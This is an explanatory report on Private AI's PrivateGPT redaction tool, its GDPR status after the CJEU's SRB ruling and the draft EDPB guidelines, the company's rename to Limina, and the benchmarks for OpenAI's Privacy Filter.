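If a redacted prompt were no longer personal data, the GDPR would not apply to it and a company could send it to OpenAI freely. For the company itself, however, the prompt remains personal data as long as the company holds PrivateGPT's table of placeholders and originals. Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that no one can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. The table is such additional information, because the shop can use it to tell that [NAME_1] is Maria Lopez.

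OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it doesn't have the table. The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It hadn't told them that it would pass pseudonymised versions of their comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, and some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

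The EU's highest court ruled on the dispute on 4 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The judges held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether it counts as personal data depends on whether the recipient has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying the person. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines the key terms identically.

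This seems to help PrivateGPT's users, because OpenAI usually can't tell who [NAME_1] is. But the court also held that an organisation's duty to disclose who will receive people's data depends on what the organisation knew when it collected the data (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). By this reasoning, the shop must mention OpenAI in its privacy notice even if OpenAI receives only placeholders.

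The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, went further in draft guidelines of July 2026. Fritz and Pfleger (2026) explain that the EDPB treats data as personal for a processor (a firm that handles data on another organisation's instructions) whenever it is personal for the organisation giving the instructions. Their example is a retailer that sends coded customer records to an analytics provider. The data remains personal for both because the retailer can decode it, even though the provider can't.

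The furniture shop is in almost the same position. Under OpenAI's standard terms for businesses, OpenAI acts as a processor, so on the EDPB's view it receives personal data even if the redaction is perfect. The answer could be different for an ordinary ChatGPT account. If OpenAI uses a chat for its own purposes, such as training, it is no longer just a processor, and the answer depends on whether OpenAI itself can identify the person. The business terms may therefore protect the customer better, even though the redacted text certainly counts as personal data under them.

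The guidelines are not final, and lawyers have noticed a tension between them and the court's ruling. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls the EDPB's position striking because Deloitte was itself a processor in the SRB case, although the court could not take this into account.

In any case, a detection error as small as one missed surname could be enough to make a batch of prompts personal data for OpenAI. Fritz and Pfleger report that, in the EDPB's view, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Thaine described a partial remedy to Help Net Security, which is to replace "Maria" with an invented name such as "Anna" instead of a placeholder. A real name that slips through is then hard to tell from the invented ones. For chatbots, though, she considered placeholders just as good at limiting the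 risk.

EU lawmakers may still change the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. A September 2026 compromise draft from member states kept the general definition but added that pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

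The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and includes an amendment on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on the final text could not begin because the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. A rule like the one in the September draft might free OpenAI from some duties, but it wouldn't help the shop, because the shop holds the table.

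Private AI's launch promise that customers could "rest assured" of compliance was therefore too strong. Redaction helps a company meet its duties on data minimisation and security, but it still needs a legal basis, a proper contract with OpenAI and an honest privacy notice.

### Thaine's views since 2023

Thaine later spoke less confidently about compliance. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, she called the GDPR a "wishful regulation" because much of the technology needed to comply with it "doesn't even exist yet". For example, if a customer asks for all the data a company holds about them, the company may have to search years of emails and call recordings. She meant the phrase partly as praise, since the law had pushed companies to develop compliance tools, and her view also suited her own business, which sold one.

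She was far more critical of proposals to regulate AI to prevent a "rogue" system from threatening humanity, an idea she had called "utterly absurd". She argued that rules bind only people who care about them, while a hostile state or a large criminal group could train a dangerous model regardless. The only real defence, she said, would be AI capable of countering such a model. This is a reasonable point about deliberate misuse, but it overlooks accidents at companies that follow the rules. She did support regulating present harms such as bias. She expected new AI laws to change little for personal data because data protection law already covered most of it.

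In May 2024, Thaine complained at an MIT conference that developers can't be expected to build technology for rules "that even regulators don't necessarily agree upon", as Rappler (2024) reports. She also talked about clues that a simple filter would miss. Under HIPAA, for instance, software that hides a patient's month of birth also has to detect zodiac signs.

By January 2025, Thaine was concerned about leaks from embeddings as well as prompts, as she discussed in TWIML AI's *Ensuring Privacy for Any LLM with Patricia Thaine* (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and companies store embeddings so that a chatbot can search their documents. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text from these numbers. A company that redacts its prompts but stores embeddings of unredacted files has therefore protected only part of its data.

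Her most recent position is also her most careful. In April 2026, as chair of Limina, she discussed health data in HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026). According to the episode summary, the goal is to remove names and also keep the risk of re-identification, including through quasi-identifiers, below 0.04%, or one in 2,500. This is a much weaker claim than the "no risk of disclosure" on PrivateGPT's product page, and others can check it. A hospital can estimate the risk before it shares a set of records, for example by counting how many patients share the same age, district and diagnosis. An employer would find this much harder for prompts that its staff write one at a time.

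## How was PrivateGPT received, and what became of it?

Four news items on the launch were friendly, and only one contained original reporting. In that article, published on IT Business, Paul Barker interviewed Thaine for IT World Canada. He asked whether ChatGPT's March bug meant more privacy violations were coming, what PrivateGPT would cost and whether it would work with other chatbots. Thaine gave no price, but predicted the product would become a "gold standard reference architecture" for companies that use outside AI services. Barker didn't ask how much personal data the software missed, and quoted no customer, rival or independent expert.

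The technology news site VentureBeat took its quotations from the press release but added a comparison with Masked-AI, a free, open-source tool that does much the same job. The cloud security company Cado Security had released it at the end of March, about a month before PrivateGPT came out. Masked-AI replaces names, card numbers, email addresses, phone numbers, web links and IP addresses with placeholders before a request goes to OpenAI. That list is much shorter than Private AI's 50-odd types, but it covers much of what a customer service department would want to hide. VentureBeat didn't try either tool or compare how well they work.

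VentureBeat also misreported the restoring step. According to the press release, PrivateGPT puts the personal data back into ChatGPT's answer. VentureBeat wrote that the software was "repopulating the PII with placeholder data", which describes redaction again. A reader would have expected the final answer to contain placeholders such as [NAME_1] instead of names. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) then summarised VentureBeat's article in one sentence of a news digest, mentioning only the redaction. The digest also reported Samsung's ban on chatbots three items further down, without connecting it to PrivateGPT.

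Help Net Security's *PrivateGPT enables users to share only necessary information with OpenAI's chatbot* follows the press release most closely. It repeats Private AI's promise that customers can "rest assured" of compliance as its own claim. It also says the March bug potentially exposed phone numbers, which were not on OpenAI's list of exposed billing details.

None of the four outlets tested the product or quoted a critic. As a result, three of them repeated without challenge Thaine's mistaken claim that the GDPR requires consent for all uses of personal data. The fourth, IAPP, ran only one sentence, which did not include the claim.

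### Another program called PrivateGPT

In the same month, Iván Martínez Toro, Daniel Gallego Vico and Pablo Orgaz released an open-source program also called PrivateGPT. The program is unrelated to Private AI and answers questions about a user's own documents. It splits the documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. When the user asks a question, it looks for the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. In the first version, the model ran entirely on the user's computer and needed no internet connection.

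Private AI's product hides personal data from an outside model, while the open-source program used no outside model. It therefore didn't rely on a detector that could miss personal data, and it protected source code and business plans as well as names. But users had to supply the computing power, and in 2023 the models they could run themselves were weaker than ChatGPT.

The difference later became less clear. Newer versions of the open-source program can also use OpenAI's models, in which case they send the passages to OpenAI. The developers still promise in their description that "no data leaves your execution environment at any point", but this is true only if the user chooses a local model.

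Product Hunt, a site where people announce and rate new software, lists a different product with the same name. *PrivateGPT* (2023) describes it as an "offline personal AI assistant" that answers questions about documents. It launched on 26 May 2023 and has a rating of 4.7 from three reviews, which are easy to mistake for reviews of Private AI's product.

Reviews of Private AI's software under its current name, Limina, are scarce and don't concern the chatbot product. On Product Hunt's *Limina* page, one commenter wrote that the software handled documents in several languages, and another that it caught details in clinical notes that they would have missed. Neither gave any numbers. The software review site G2 credits Limina with several features based on 10 or 11 user reviews, but this shows only that the features exist, not how well they work.

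### From Private AI to Limina

On 15 August 2025, Private AI announced Jonathan Niednagel as its new chief executive and said it had shifted its focus to healthcare and life sciences. Graciano (2025) wrote in *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO* that he had more than two decades of experience building up software companies, and reported the change of focus in *PAI Goes All In on Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

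Private AI's sales pitch also changed, from telling employers in 2023 how to keep personal data away from a chatbot to telling hospitals and research organisations in 2025 how to use data they already had. According to Graciano, these organisations' experts worked with only 20% of the available information because the rest was in notes and other free text. Removing personal data from such text is one way to make it available for research, so the underlying technology was still useful, but the chatbot was no longer the main reason to buy it.

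The company changed its name to Limina between those announcements and 27 April 2026, when HLTH published an interview with Thaine, by then the company's chair. The old name, Private AI, had kept attracting customers who wanted a language model to run on their own machines, which the company doesn't sell. The name "PrivateGPT" was open to the same misunderstanding, and people searching for it could find an open-source program that offered what those customers wanted.

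Thaine said in the interview that Providence Health, an American hospital group, has used Private AI's software since the company's early days to train chatbots for patients and doctors. The software removes personal data from the chatbots' training text, rather than from each question as PrivateGPT does.

Limina still sells to companies far outside healthcare. Limina's *What Japan's Enterprises Know About AI* (2026), a press release of 14 August, names the bank MUFG, the technology group SoftBank and the technology company Macnica among eight large customers in Japan. Limina doesn't say there what MUFG or SoftBank use the software for. Macnica also sells the software, and Macnica's *Private AI* offers it to Japanese companies for use with language models, which is close to PrivateGPT's original purpose. Worldwide, Limina claims "dozens of customers", including start-ups, hospitals and Fortune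 500 companies, and says several of them each send its software billions of requests a month.

In the press release, Limina also compares its own "99.5%+ detection accuracy" with 60–70% for tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The two figures can't be on the same scale if the first still uses Private AI's measure from 2023, which counted missed words as a share of all words in the text. On that measure, a tool could score 65% only if it missed personal data that made up 35% of all the words in the test. The lower figures look more like the share of personal data that the rival tools found. On Product Hunt, Limina claims only "less than half the error rate of leading alternatives", but by the press release's figures, its error rate would be 60 to 80 times lower.

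### What is left of PrivateGPT

PrivateGPT remains in Limina's documentation as a guide for developers. The guide includes a diagram of the "PrivateGPT workflow" and sample code that redacts a prompt, sends it to OpenAI and restores the answer. The code calls GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, and Limina tested it with a 2023 version of OpenAI's programming library. Limina still lists the restoring function in the latest version of its programming interface, so a company could build PrivateGPT from Limina's parts and connect it to a newer model.

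Limina is more cautious about restoring redacted data than Private AI was at the launch. In its FAQ, the company warns that any system that can do this "may be in breach of regulatory requirements" and tells customers to check with their own security and compliance teams. It adds that quasi-identifiers can accumulate over time and weaken privacy.

### OpenAI's own filter

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data in text. Anyone may download it, change it and use it commercially. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so users can redact text before it leaves their machine. It therefore avoids the problem Thaine complained about in the HLTH interview, that cloud providers make hospitals send their data elsewhere.

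Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI* links the release to people's habit of pasting personal data into chatbots. It is harder to establish how often employees do this, because OpenAI gives no figure in its announcement and Samsung's known leaks come from a single division.

Privacy Filter looks for eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no categories for diagnoses, occupations or ages, which Private AI's software also detects. The model labels every word in a single pass, using the words on both sides. A second step then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the software doesn't cut a name or an address in half.

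It also only masks personal information, whereas PrivateGPT restored the original details in the chatbot's reply. In OpenAI's example, an email from Maya Chen to a colleague named Jordan, both names become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. If a chatbot used that placeholder in a reply, there would be no way to tell which name to restore. A developer would have to number the placeholders and keep a table of the originals, as PrivateGPT did.

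OpenAI (2026) published much more detailed test results for Privacy Filter in its model card, the model's technical description, than Private AI did for PrivateGPT. On PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of artificial texts, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it flagged was personal data. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, it found about 80%, and only 41% of what it flagged counted as personal data. OpenAI attributes this partly to the labelling, since the test treats only the questioner's details as personal data. After training on a tenth of the available examples, the model scored about 96% on both measures.

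OpenAI also tested how much the model depends on clues. It generated short English texts in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the personal data, came after it or was missing:

| Type of data | Recall without a clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Dates | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% | 37% |
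| All eight categories | 58% | 86% | 71% |

These texts are deliberately simple, and a real email usually provides more context. But people also paste bare lists of phone numbers and addresses into chatbots, and the model would probably miss many of them. It also missed about a third of the personal data when OpenAI spelled out the digits as words, as a phone call transcript might.

The day after the release, Tonic.ai, which sells competing redaction software, ran Privacy Filter on more than 500 real documents and reported much worse results in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*. With its default settings, the model found 38% of the personal data in health records and 10% of that in web pages. Tonic.ai's own product did far better on all four kinds of text tested.

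Part of the gap comes from different definitions of what should be hidden. OpenAI designed the model to leave public information alone, and Tonic.ai's examples of misses include a company's customer support address, which OpenAI might not want to hide. Other misses are clear failures, such as the last four digits of a customer's card in an example modelled on a call transcript. Tonic.ai could recover nearly all the missed items in its examples by changing the settings, but the model then flagged five times as much text, including words such as "our" and "please".

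For Limina, Tonic.ai's results after further training may matter more. After training on 500 labelled documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.92 on health records, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines recall with the share of flagged text that is correct. With 2,000, it matched Tonic.ai's product at 0.95. It improved more slowly on legal documents, call transcripts and web pages, and was still behind on all three after 10,000. The free model therefore caught up most easily in healthcare, the field Limina had chosen eight months earlier. A hospital would still need people to label the records and maintain the system. Tonic.ai didn't test Limina's software.

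Other organisations soon offered Privacy Filter too. Amazon's cloud business added it to its model catalogue on 13 July 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026). The University of California San Diego runs a copy for users of its AI service, but according to Triton AI's *Privacy Filter*, the service returns only a set of scores for each piece of text. Users have to turn the scores into redactions themselves.

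OpenAI makes weaker promises for its free model, Privacy Filter, than Private AI made for PrivateGPT. OpenAI warns that the model doesn't guarantee anonymity or prove compliance, and that it can't replace a policy review where the stakes are high. It recommends that organisations test the model on their own texts before using it, and that people check the results in medical, legal and financial work.
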